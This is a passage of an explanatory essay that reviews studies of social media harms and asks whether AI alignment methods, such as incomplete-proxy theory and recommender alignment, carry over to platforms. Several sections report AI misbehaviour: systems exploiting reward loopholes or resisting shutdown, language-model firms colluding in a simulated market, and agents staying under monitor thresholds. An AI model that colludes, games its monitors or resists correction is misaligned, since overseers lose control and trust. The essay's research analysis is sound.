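The model assumes that the reflective self is the better judge of what is good for the user. Someone who enjoys an idle hour and feels guilty afterwards might not agree that the guilt is the truer judgment. The model also can't establish how moreish any real platform is. But it does show that a well-meaning company can harm its users by trusting a measure that looks like their own choice. A company that earns money from every item doesn't have that excuse, because it profits most from the longest sessions.

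### How much use is unwanted?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. The 2020 experiment covered six major platforms and included about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*. Some participants were paid to cut their use for about three weeks, and others got a tool for setting their own daily limits.

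The paid participants used the apps 39 percent less while the payments lasted and somewhat less afterwards, which suggests that use is partly habit. The limits reduced use by 16 percent, although nobody paid people to set them. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to limit their future use, so Allcott and colleagues treat these voluntary limits as evidence of a self-control problem. They also found that people were partly unaware of the problem and gave too little thought to how habits form. They arrived at the 31 percent figure by fitting an economic model to these results and estimating how much people would use the apps without the self-control problem.

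An hour a day would then become about 41 minutes. That is a large change, but it also means that people would choose more than two-thirds of their present use with their self-control intact. Kleinberg's formula gives a rough idea of what this is worth. With the values in the table above, unwanted items make up 31 percent of a session when p is about 0.69, and the user's net gain is then 2.75 instead of 5. The platform would be wasting nearly half of the benefit it could provide, and people would still be better off with it than without it. (The translation is loose, because the two models define unwanted use differently.)

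Both treatments in this experiment changed how long people spent on the apps but didn't change the apps themselves. The results are good evidence that many people want to use social media less and can do so with a little help. They don't show whether the endless feed, the notifications, the ranking or friends' posts made the apps hard to stop using.

### Apps that users wish nobody had

Some unwanted use is not impulsive. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would normally treat these sums as the benefit a student gets from the app.

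The researchers then asked about a month in which students at the same university would leave together. On average, students were willing to pay $28 for this with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

These answers are consistent if being left out is worse than taking part. If a campus without TikTok is valued at zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$28, because students would pay $28 for a campus without it. Quitting while everyone else stays is $59 worse, or −$87. A student who opens the app therefore avoids a loss of $59, and a company that measured this would conclude that the app had made the student happy.

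A rule that applies to everyone could get users out of this trap, which is an argument for limits that cover several platforms at once, like the one-hour limit that Meta offered to accept if YouTube and TikTok did the same. Better self-control won't get them out, because a student can think carefully and still be right to stay. Removing endless scroll might not help much either.

The students had to imagine a campus without TikTok and may have misjudged how much they would like it. College students are also unusually dependent on knowing what their friends are doing. The questions were about entire products, so the answers don't show which part of TikTok the students would have been glad to lose.

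### What likes teach

A like is a small reward for the person who posted. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, asked whether these rewards teach people to express outrage. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half were less political and had tweeted about a passenger who was dragged off a United Airlines plane. The researchers used a classifier trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to identify which of the collected tweets expressed moral outrage.

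When an outraged tweet got twice as many likes and shares as usual, its author expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted. The comparison adjusted for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how outraged they had been that week and how much feedback their other tweets received. For negative tweets in general, the effect was smaller among the political users and absent among the others, so feedback seems to reinforce outrage in particular.

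An increase of two or three percent is small, but if each further doubling had the same effect, a tweet that got 5,000 likes instead of 5 would be followed by 22 to 34 percent more outrage. The effect may therefore matter most for politicians and others with a large audience. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Like Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, this suggests that experienced users are a poor sample for studying how a feature shapes people.

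The tweets can't prove that likes caused the increase in outrage, because a growing scandal can bring an outraged tweet more likes on Monday and give its author more to be outraged about on Tuesday. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter where the researchers controlled the feedback, and positive feedback again increased outrage. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) supports the general idea that social rewards shape how people post, using four large datasets from real platforms and an experiment in which changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting. The experiments isolate the effect of a design feature, but only on imitation platforms and for a short time.

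Much weaker evidence comes from comparing people's feelings when they have and haven't been using a platform. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports that the same person felt 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when using Twitter. The increase could come from likes, from ranking, or from the news that made the person open Twitter.

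Whether this harms the user is also unclear. Outrage can move people to act against an injustice, and a person whose outraged tweets do well may be glad they did. The complaint would have to be that the like count changed what people say without their noticing, or that everyone else then has to read the outrage.

### Sharing without thinking

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that platforms also train people to share. Likes and comments reward people for sharing whatever attracts attention, and with enough repetition sharing becomes a habit. In three studies, they showed Facebook users 16 headlines with a simulated share button and asked how automatic sharing was for them. The 15 percent with the strongest habits made 30 to 40 percent of all shares of false headlines.

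Those three studies have serious problems. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025) reanalyzed one of them and found that its group of "weak" sharers had a habit score below the lowest possible score. The paper's figures for that group were a statistical model's predictions about people who could not exist. The paper's measure of discernment, meaning how well people's sharing separated true from false headlines, also exaggerated the difference between habitual sharers and others. On a simpler measure, the most habitual sharers made a good choice only 3.6 percentage points less often than the least habitual. Ceylan and colleagues rejected most of the criticism and said they had replicated the results many times, but I find the reanalysis convincing about the size of the effect.

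The fourth study is more useful because it changed the rewards. About 600 people decided whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and holding back false ones, another for doing the reverse, and a third earned no points. Everyone then decided which of 16 new headlines to share, as they normally would, without earning points.

| Earlier reward | True headlines shared | False headlines shared |
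|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% |
| For accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| For misinformation | 54% | 33% |

The accuracy rewards still improved what people shared after the rewards stopped, without reducing how much they shared, which should interest a company that depends on engagement. But the whole improvement came from sharing more true headlines. People who had earned points for accuracy shared just as many false headlines as people who had earned nothing.

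Transparent Replications found fewer and smaller faults in this study. The study's main weakness is that it tested people straight after the training, so it can't show that a habit lasts for weeks. The researchers also knew which headlines were true. A platform that wanted to reward accuracy would need to know this about millions of posts, or use another proxy.

### Notifications and endless scrolling

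Notifications are easy to test because a phone can hold them back and deliver them later. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a two-week experiment that did this with 237 people. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. People who got no notifications gained little and became more anxious about what they were missing. This result resembles the invented messaging app, where some reminders were better than none or five. The experiment isolates the effect of notifications well because the messages themselves were the same in every group. However, all the outcomes were self-reported over a short period, and participants almost certainly knew which treatment they had.

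Endless scrolling is harder to isolate because researchers outside the companies can't easily make TikTok's feed end, so they have mostly interrupted it instead. In *Scrolling in the Deep*, Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) gave 72 people an Android app that detected when they had scrolled for 15 minutes without a pause on any of six platforms. The app then covered the screen with a message saying it was time for a break. Users could tap "okay" and carry on, and the app recorded how long they took to stop.

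How users responded to the message depended on their situation. People who were at home and in a bad mood took longer to stop. Doing something else at the same time, such as cooking, helped people in a bad mood stop sooner. Sleepy users resented the message less but didn't act on it. This doesn't fit easily with Kleinberg's model, in which a break hands control to the reflective self, because these users seem to have agreed with the message on reflection and still kept scrolling.

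A larger study, *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026), compared three ways of interrupting people as they scrolled through short videos. It followed 104 people for a week. After 15 minutes of scrolling, their phone either showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the picture gradually harder to see, or vibrated more and more. The fading and vibration built up over three and a half minutes. The pop-up stopped people fastest, but those who didn't stop at once soon came to rate it poorly, while ratings of the fading picture held up longer. Impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, while the type of interruption hardly mattered for people with little impulsivity.

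Neither study had a group that scrolled without interruption, so neither could measure how many minutes the interruptions saved. But they suggest that the 15-minute prompts in Meta's settlement will help some impulsive users, and that many tired users will agree with the prompt and keep scrolling.

Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues that switched off several attention-capturing designs, including endless scroll, and reduced distraction by 21 percent. Because the experiment switched them off together, the result doesn't show how much endless scroll contributed. Another team made people interact with each post before they could scroll to the next. Participants paid more attention to the posts but found the procedure irritating. A direct test of endless scroll would give two groups the same posts in the same order, but stop one group's feed after 50 posts and let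 the other's continue.

### When removing abuse made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), found that users' mental health got worse when the researchers reduced the abuse in their feeds, even though most people would say they want less of it.

The researchers used a browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. A Google classifier estimated what share of readers would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and the extension hid anything with an estimated share of a third or more. It closed the gap on the page, so users usually saw no sign that anything was missing. For one comparison group, it hid the same amount of content at random, and for another it hid nothing. The experiment ran once during the 2024 American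 election campaign and once in 2025. Of 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 completed the main part.

Toxic posts and comments fell from nearly 8 percent of what people saw to almost none. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher than in the comparison groups, with an uncertainty range of about 0.05 to 0.25. This equals 0.7 points out of 21 on the standard anxiety questionnaire and 1 point out of 27 on the one for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was the removal of toxic content rather than content in general.

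Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonely. Even a hostile post can bring news of a friend, and an argument shows people that those they know are around and care about something. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest change among the explanations they tested. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. Participants also rated themselves less favorably compared with others, perhaps because they no longer saw others behaving badly.

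I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it. More than half of those who enrolled are missing from the main analysis, though about equally from each group, and the researchers added the loneliness questions only partway through. The result also seems to conflict with other experiments. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed on X, people felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from their new rankings. But feeling calmer during a session is different from having fewer symptoms after six weeks, and users can still see a post that has been moved down the feed.

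The experiment changed the content of the feed but not likes, notifications or scrolling, so it isn't evidence for or against those features. It does cast doubt on the idea that a company could serve its users just by asking them what they want on reflection. A user who asked for this filter would have got it. The study also measured only readers, and the targets of the abuse may be much better off if nobody sees it.

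### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a *Nature* review of the book that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects that large and found small, mixed or no associations. She wrote that where a link did appear over time, it suggested that teenagers who were already unwell used social media more.

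Studies that follow the same children for years can check whether heavier social media use comes before poor mental health or after it. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child used social media more than was usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use, which supports Haidt. Soon afterwards, University of Manchester researchers followed 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year, for girls or boys. Both studies relied on children's own estimates of their use, and neither assigned use at random, so a change in a child's friendships could have affected both use and mood.

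Experiments can rule that out, but the large ones have studied adults. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list the main results. Leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and leaving it before the 2020 election improved a similar index by about 0.06 standard deviations. Facebook's spread from one American college to the next between 2004 and 2006 provided a natural experiment on people only slightly older than the teenagers in dispute. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations at the colleges where Facebook arrived.

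Both sides can cite effects of this size. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with major depression in the past year rose from 8 percent in 2010 to about 16 percent in 2019. If symptoms follow a bell curve, that rise requires a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly five times the 0.085 effect of Facebook's arrival at the colleges. But a shift of 0.085 would by itself raise 8 percent to a little over 9, or more than one extra case for every 100 teenagers. An average can also hide a badly affected minority. If 94 people in 100 feel no effect and six get worse by a full standard deviation, the average change is 0.06.

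Haidt's supporters also reply that a teenager who gives up Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay, so an experiment on individuals may find little benefit even if everyone would be better off without it. The work on collective traps makes this argument more plausible, but the argument is not yet evidence, because supporters could make it equally well if the real benefit were zero.

The college result is the most interesting one for the narrower dispute about design. Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006 and no like button until 2009, so the harm to those students did not come from an endless ranked feed or a count of likes. The researchers suspected that students were comparing their lives unfavorably with other people's, which requires only profiles and photographs. Today's features may have made this worse. The studies of leaving Facebook show that using it less helps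 a little on average, but they can't isolate the effect of those features, because someone who leaves gives up the feed, the likes, the notifications and the friends all at once.

Meta could measure how likes, notifications and endless feeds affect teenagers while it carries out its settlement with the states. Before it hides like counts and silences night-time notifications for everyone under 18, it could test those two changes, along with a feed that ends, on a group of teenagers. Each change would go to a random half of the group, independently of the other changes. About 12,500 teenagers would be enough to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations from any of the changes, because the whole group would be used to test each one. To measure effects that depend on whether a teenager's friends also have the change, Meta would have to assign whole schools together and would need many more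 teenagers.

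## Do the methods of alignment research work on platforms and institutions?

A product designer gains little from learning that a messaging app and a badly trained AI system fail in the same way, unless alignment researchers also have a remedy that works on the app. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which a reward that leaves something out will do damage, illustrates the problem with a content feed, and offers some remedies.

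### A reward that leaves something out

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person relies on a robot to change the world and gives it a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The robot keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can. The attributes compete for limited resources, such as users' attention, so the robot eventually has to lower one to raise another. Lowering the attributes that the proxy leaves out doesn't reduce the proxy.

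The feed has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Its value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and quality, partly because well-being is hard to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
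|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises at every stage, so designers who looked only at the proxy would see nothing wrong.

The main theorem is more general. Under two conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually brings the person's value down to any given level u or lower, however low u is. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, the second condition means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either impossible or bad. This tends to be true when each extra unit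 of an attribute is worth less than the one before, or takes more resources to produce. If the second condition fails, the guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The loss is therefore unlimited only if the omitted attributes can fall without limit. In the feed example they can't, because the limit on the squares keeps every attribute within 10 of zero. The feed ends up about a fifth worse than it started.

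A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a step toward a goal can keep a system from pursuing the goal. Suppose a dating app gives its staff 100 points when a couple meets and 5 points for each day that someone browses. Each couple that meets then stays off the app for 100 days, so making matches earns about one point a day, while endless browsing earns five. Even though a match is worth twenty times as many points as a day of browsing, the staff will keep people browsing.

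### What users and regulators change

Being able to leave an app limits how much it can harm its users, though the limit can be very weak when everyone's friends use the same app. The students asked about TikTok wanted an average of $59 to give it up alone for four weeks, so it could have become about that much worse before the average student left. People outside the app, like the victims of the WhatsApp rumors, can't protect themselves by leaving.

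The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Companies do change their targets, and regulators can force them to with taxes or bans. Harm is then no longer guaranteed, but only for as long as somebody keeps correcting the target, because each new target will leave things out too.

Another assumption is that the robot pushes the proxy as high as it will go. A product team may stop earlier because the law forbids the next step or because the measure has peaked, as opens did at five reminders. Some platforms haven't reached the point where improving one goal means worsening another. When Stray and colleagues changed the ranking on X from outside the company, users became slightly less hostile and spent more time there.

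The model is hard to apply to a platform because it isn't clear who counts as the person giving the orders. In the feed example, the designers care about well-being and lose out when it falls. A company that cares only about revenue, and rewards revenue, has left out nothing it wants, so the theorem predicts no loss for it. The theorem makes a prediction about users only if we treat society as the person giving the orders, but society doesn't set the company's targets. The theorem explains failures of direct alignment well. It also describes the damage from failures of social alignment well enough, but its remedies require a power that users don't have.

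### Updating the proxy

One remedy in the paper is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. Regulators already do a little of this. Meta's night-time block for teenagers protects some of their sleep, whatever the feed is optimized for. But somebody has to know in advance which attributes need protecting.

The other remedy is to let the person review the results at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing, since a reckless robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, which means that it lowers an omitted attribute only to make room for a rewarded one. At each review the person should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

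sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

Here s is the amount of the attribute, U is the value to the person and C is the use of limited resources. Sensitivity is roughly the value gained by putting a little more of the resources into that attribute. In the feed example it equals 1/(2s), so the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. Revenue is the scarcest at the start, with a sensitivity of 0.5, and the designers are right to reward it. By the third row of the table, revenue's sensitivity has fallen to 0.07 while well-being's has risen to 0.5, and the designers should have switched long before.

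Combining the two remedies works better in theory. The person rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes, holds the others fixed, and repeats. Starting from the third row, one round moves revenue and well-being from 7 and 1 to 5 and 5, and the next does the same for quality and diversity. Total value rises from 16 to 18 to 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges on the best outcome, given some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C.

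A company could follow this procedure without any machine learning, and it is more specific than the usual advice to choose better metrics. But it requires the company to measure well-being, and the company used a proxy partly because well-being is hard to measure. The procedure makes most sense for things that are too expensive to measure every day but can be measured occasionally, for example with a survey of users every few months.

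The method also requires reviews to be fast compared with the optimization. A company can check its numbers every week, but the European Commission needed more than two years to reach a preliminary finding against Meta. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not obstruct changes to its proxy, but companies obstruct regulators by lobbying and going to court.

### Incomplete contracts

Much of the model comes from economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of a reward function to someone drafting a contract. A perfect contract, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a "complete contingent contract", would state what each side must do in every possible situation. Real contracts have gaps because people make mistakes, because thinking through every case takes a lot of time and effort, and because courts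 can't enforce some terms. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. This definition covers many problems that AI researchers had treated separately, including harmful side effects and systems that exploit loopholes in their reward or resist being switched off.

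When a contract with a builder doesn't mention the neighbor's fence, the builder still knows not to knock it down, and a court will probably hold the builder liable for doing so. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in a reward function unless designers supply it. The comparison shows AI researchers what human institutions have that AI systems may lack. It is much less useful to someone regulating a platform, who already has contract law and the courts. Here economists and lawyers are helping AI researchers, but the case for extending alignment research to platforms and institutions depends on AI researchers being able to help economists and lawyers.

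### Recommender systems as a training ground

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that work on platforms would help both sides. They used "aligning" a recommender system to mean, above all, getting it to give people what they would want if they had more information and more time to think. They suggested, among other things, a monthly summary of how someone had divided their time between politics, sports and other subjects, with a way to ask for a different mix.

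They mainly argued that aligning recommender systems is practice for aligning much more powerful AI. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate these systems, which makes them a severe test of robustness. The systems also have to infer what people value from feedback that is plentiful but unreliable. Because the platforms have billions of users and run experiments all the time, researchers could quickly find out which ideas fail.

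Vendrov and Nixon then estimated the direct benefit. They used published figures for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix to put total use at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time every year. They guessed that aligned recommendations would make this time 1 percent better, which comes to 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year. One QALY is a year of life in full health.

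The answer depends on the guess of 1 percent, which did not come from a study. Vendrov and Nixon thought the total could be a hundred times too high or too low, which gives a range from 10,000 to 100 million. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

Their figures also imply a value for the training ground. They took an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that eliminating AI risk would be worth 3 billion QALYs a year, and guessed that solving recommender alignment would reduce the risk by 0.01 to 0.1 percent. That reduction would be worth between 300,000 and 3 million QALYs a year, about as much as the direct benefit, though this estimate is even less certain.

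Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the post gave almost no evidence of a problem. The post linked to four sources for the harms of recommender systems. Two were news articles, which Shah ignored on principle. One was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones making it harder to think, which could equally be due to email. Vendrov agreed that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative" and added a note to the post, but said that the main argument didn't depend on this evidence.

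Shah thought it did matter, because someone who isn't fixing a known problem can't tell whether a change will help or hurt. Suppose a company trains its recommender on what people say they value after reflection. It might collect too few answers and recommend something terrible in a situation the answers didn't cover. Or people might reject all their "unvirtuous fun" on reflection, and then stop using a product they had enjoyed. The later experiment that hid abusive posts supports Shah's caution, because it seems to have made people lonelier. But there is also better evidence of harm now, including the estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, which weakens Shah's original complaint.

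Shah also advised anyone whose real aim was to align advanced AI to work on that directly. This advice has become easier to follow because researchers who want to study a widely used system that learns from human feedback can now study chatbots, which are closer to the systems they worry about.

### Would companies do the work anyway?

Vendrov and Nixon considered this the most serious objection to their proposal. They expected aligned recommender systems to arrive eventually, because companies would invest heavily once somebody had shown that such systems were practical and profitable. They cited the precedent of AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognizing images. Google didn't invent AlexNet but soon spent enormous sums on neural networks. Their middle estimate was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring this moment three years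 closer. In the worst case, the extra researchers would make no difference.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied that they didn't know how to measure alignment at all. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix gave them the documentaries and more of them canceled, it would be unclear what they had wanted. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it should be aligned with its customers as long as they spend their money on what they want. Another reader, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, proposed that, at a minimum, people should be better off with recommendations than without them.

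The engineer's point about subscriptions suggests that Vendrov and Nixon were too optimistic about platforms that sell advertising. Instagram was still setting targets for minutes of daily use in 2022, three years after their post. Companies have good reason to develop aligned recommendations without outside help if these make money. If they lose money, companies won't adopt a better technique just because it exists, though its existence could make it easier for a regulator to demand a change.

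### Ranking a feed by its users' values

The most direct attempt to apply an alignment method to a platform comes from Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They started from a list of 19 basic values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so that neighbors go together and opposites conflict. A language model, GPT-4o, scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. The user then set a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and a browser-based system sorted the posts by

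score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is the post's score on one value and each w is the user's weight. The formula has the same form as X's own ranking score, but with values in place of predicted likes and replies.

In one experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side and tried to pick the one that favored a value they held strongly. They were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another, 250 people used sliders to weight the values themselves. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 73 percent of the time, and those who changed several recognized it 62 percent of the time.

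Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the values in the feeds that X had chosen. Hedonism and stimulation were the strongest. Values concerned with the self scored 4.1 on average, and values concerned with other people 1.6. When people could adjust all the sliders, they mostly turned up values such as caring and equality. The resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, and the two feeds put any two posts in the same order about 53 percent of the time.

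From this, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because sorting posts alphabetically, or by almost anything else unrelated to X's ranking, would also give a figure near zero. They also didn't compare X's ranking with a chronological feed, so hedonism may be prominent simply because people like to post about having fun. GPT-4o was less accurate than an individual human rater on only three of the 19 values, and by a small margin, but two of the three were hedonism and stimulation.

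The experiments tested whether people could recognize their new feed, not whether they preferred it, would keep using it or would be better off. Each person took part in a single session, and the system could only rearrange posts that X had already selected. The result is still encouraging for the technique, since the new feeds reflected people's stated values well enough for them to notice.

Readers can also disagree about which values a post expresses. *Whose Values?* (2025) collected 32,370 judgments of 5,211 posts from 1,079 people, and found enough disagreement to justify building a classifier that adapts to each reader after a few sample judgments. A platform that used one classifier for everyone would therefore give some users a feed based on how other people interpret the posts.

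Together with the rankings that reduced hostility between parties, this is the best evidence that alignment methods can improve a platform. All of it concerns learned ranking. The methods would do little for a forward button, which has no ranking to change, and they don't give the company a reason to adopt them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that engagement often decides what platforms launch. User controls also have the weakness that most people never use them. Vendrov guessed that 99 percent of Facebook users would ignore a switch for inflammatory political news, so no engineer there would be rewarded for building one.

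### What can be copied and adjusted

AI developers can copy a system and test it thousands of times, look inside it, and change its behavior by gradient descent, which makes small, repeated adjustments to its parameters. A commenter on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* pointed out that reformers can do none of this with institutions. Institutions consist partly of human brains, which researchers can't inspect in the same way, and partly of buildings and equipment, which are hard to copy. Reformers also usually face institutions that are already powerful, whereas the most powerful AI systems don't exist yet.

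The post's author replied that people who build institutions already face something like the technical alignment problem, and haven't fully solved it. Aligning an AI that runs the central bank wouldn't avoid the problem, because the AI would need to be aligned with something. Aligning it with another institution would raise the same problem, and aligning it with some combination of everyone's preferences would raise a different one.

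The commenter is right about companies but much less right about their products. A platform can show different versions of its app to randomly chosen users and compare the results. About 17,000 users per version are enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, if users don't affect each other. A platform with 100 million users could therefore compare more than 5,000 versions at once.

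It also has many parameters. X's ranking formula has a weight for each of fifteen actions. X could raise each weight slightly for a separate, randomly chosen half of its users and estimate the effects of all fifteen changes in one experiment. It could then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that did better, and repeat. This is a slow and noisy version of gradient descent. The same method would work equally well on the number of reminders or the length of a feed.

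Tests like these are useful only if they measure the right outcome. The invented messaging company found its five reminders by experiment, and having more users would only have helped it find them sooner. If X adjusted its weights to improve answers to a well-being survey, it would have to wait weeks for each round of results and might end up pleasing the people who answer surveys rather than users in general. Measuring effects that spread between friends would still require experiments on whole communities.

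The company itself is far harder to experiment on. A company with 50 product teams that paid half of them for opens and half for users' satisfaction could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, over 25 times the smallest it could detect among users. It has only one board and one chief executive, so it can't compare two versions of either. Alignment methods are therefore most promising for the part of a platform that the company can already change at will, and least promising for the incentives that determine how the company changes it.

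### Rules for groups of AI agents

Some researchers now want to align AI agents the way societies restrain companies. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training can't guarantee good behavior from a group of agents, since agents that behave well alone may still learn to collude. They propose leaving the agents' goals as they are and changing what the agents gain from each action. If an action is normally worth u to an agent and the penalty for it is S, the action is now worth u − S. When S is larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking the rules, obeying them becomes its best choice.

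In the example of the two companies whose boards could keep or drop their meetings with an automated chief executive, each company gained one unit by dropping the meetings, whatever the other did. A fine of 1.5 units for dropping them turns that gain into a loss of half a unit, so both companies keep the meetings and get 3 units each instead of 2. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to be more than 2 units.

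Pierucci and colleagues put such penalties into a "governance graph", a public diagram of the states an agent can be in, such as active, fined or suspended, and what moves it between them. One program checks the agents' public actions for violations, and another applies the penalties and keeps a permanent log. Neither requires access to an agent's thinking. In economics, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) addresses the related problem of how to get honesty and obedience from AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown.

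In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the graph in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and prices fell as output rose. Such firms can collude without communicating by each specializing in a different good. The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the models' instructions banned collusion, and one with monitoring and fines. They ran each version 90 times, using three models and pairing each with itself and with the others.

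| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and fines | 6% | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and one of the models colluded more under it. Fines reduced collusion for every model and pair. They didn't work by deterrence alone, because 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning, fine or suspension, and the system issued 427 fines in total.

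The result may overstate how much the firms' behavior improved, because the researchers calculated the collusion score from concentration and specialization, the same two measures the monitoring program checked. A firm that learned to stay under the thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way would have scored well. Total profits fell by 16 percent, which could mean collusion had decreased, but the fines also came out of profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law could defeat fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms omits much of what real markets contain.

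Here too, AI research borrows a method from institutions. Competition authorities have long fined colluding companies, and they know without using a governance graph that penalties work better than a code of conduct. But groups of AI agents do remove one obstacle to studying institutions, because researchers can copy a whole group and run it again under different rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a program of such comparisons, in the hope that they will also improve the understanding of collective intelligence in general.

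If that happened, AI research would offer something new to people who design rules for companies, but the results might not transfer. The simulated voters who segregated by party did so largely because their instructions told them whom to hate. Pierucci and colleagues also note that human institutions rely on conscience and reputation as well as fines, and that AI agents may have no reliable equivalent. A written ban that language models ignore might therefore restrain human managers. A simple test would be to put human players in the same simulated market under the same three sets of rules.

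## Do commercial incentives carry over into AI systems?

If commercial incentives also shaped AI models, even alignment researchers with no interest in messaging apps would have a practical reason to study them. Companies that sell chatbots count daily users and collect ratings, much as social platforms do, and use the results to decide how the next version of a model will behave.

### Training a model to win an audience

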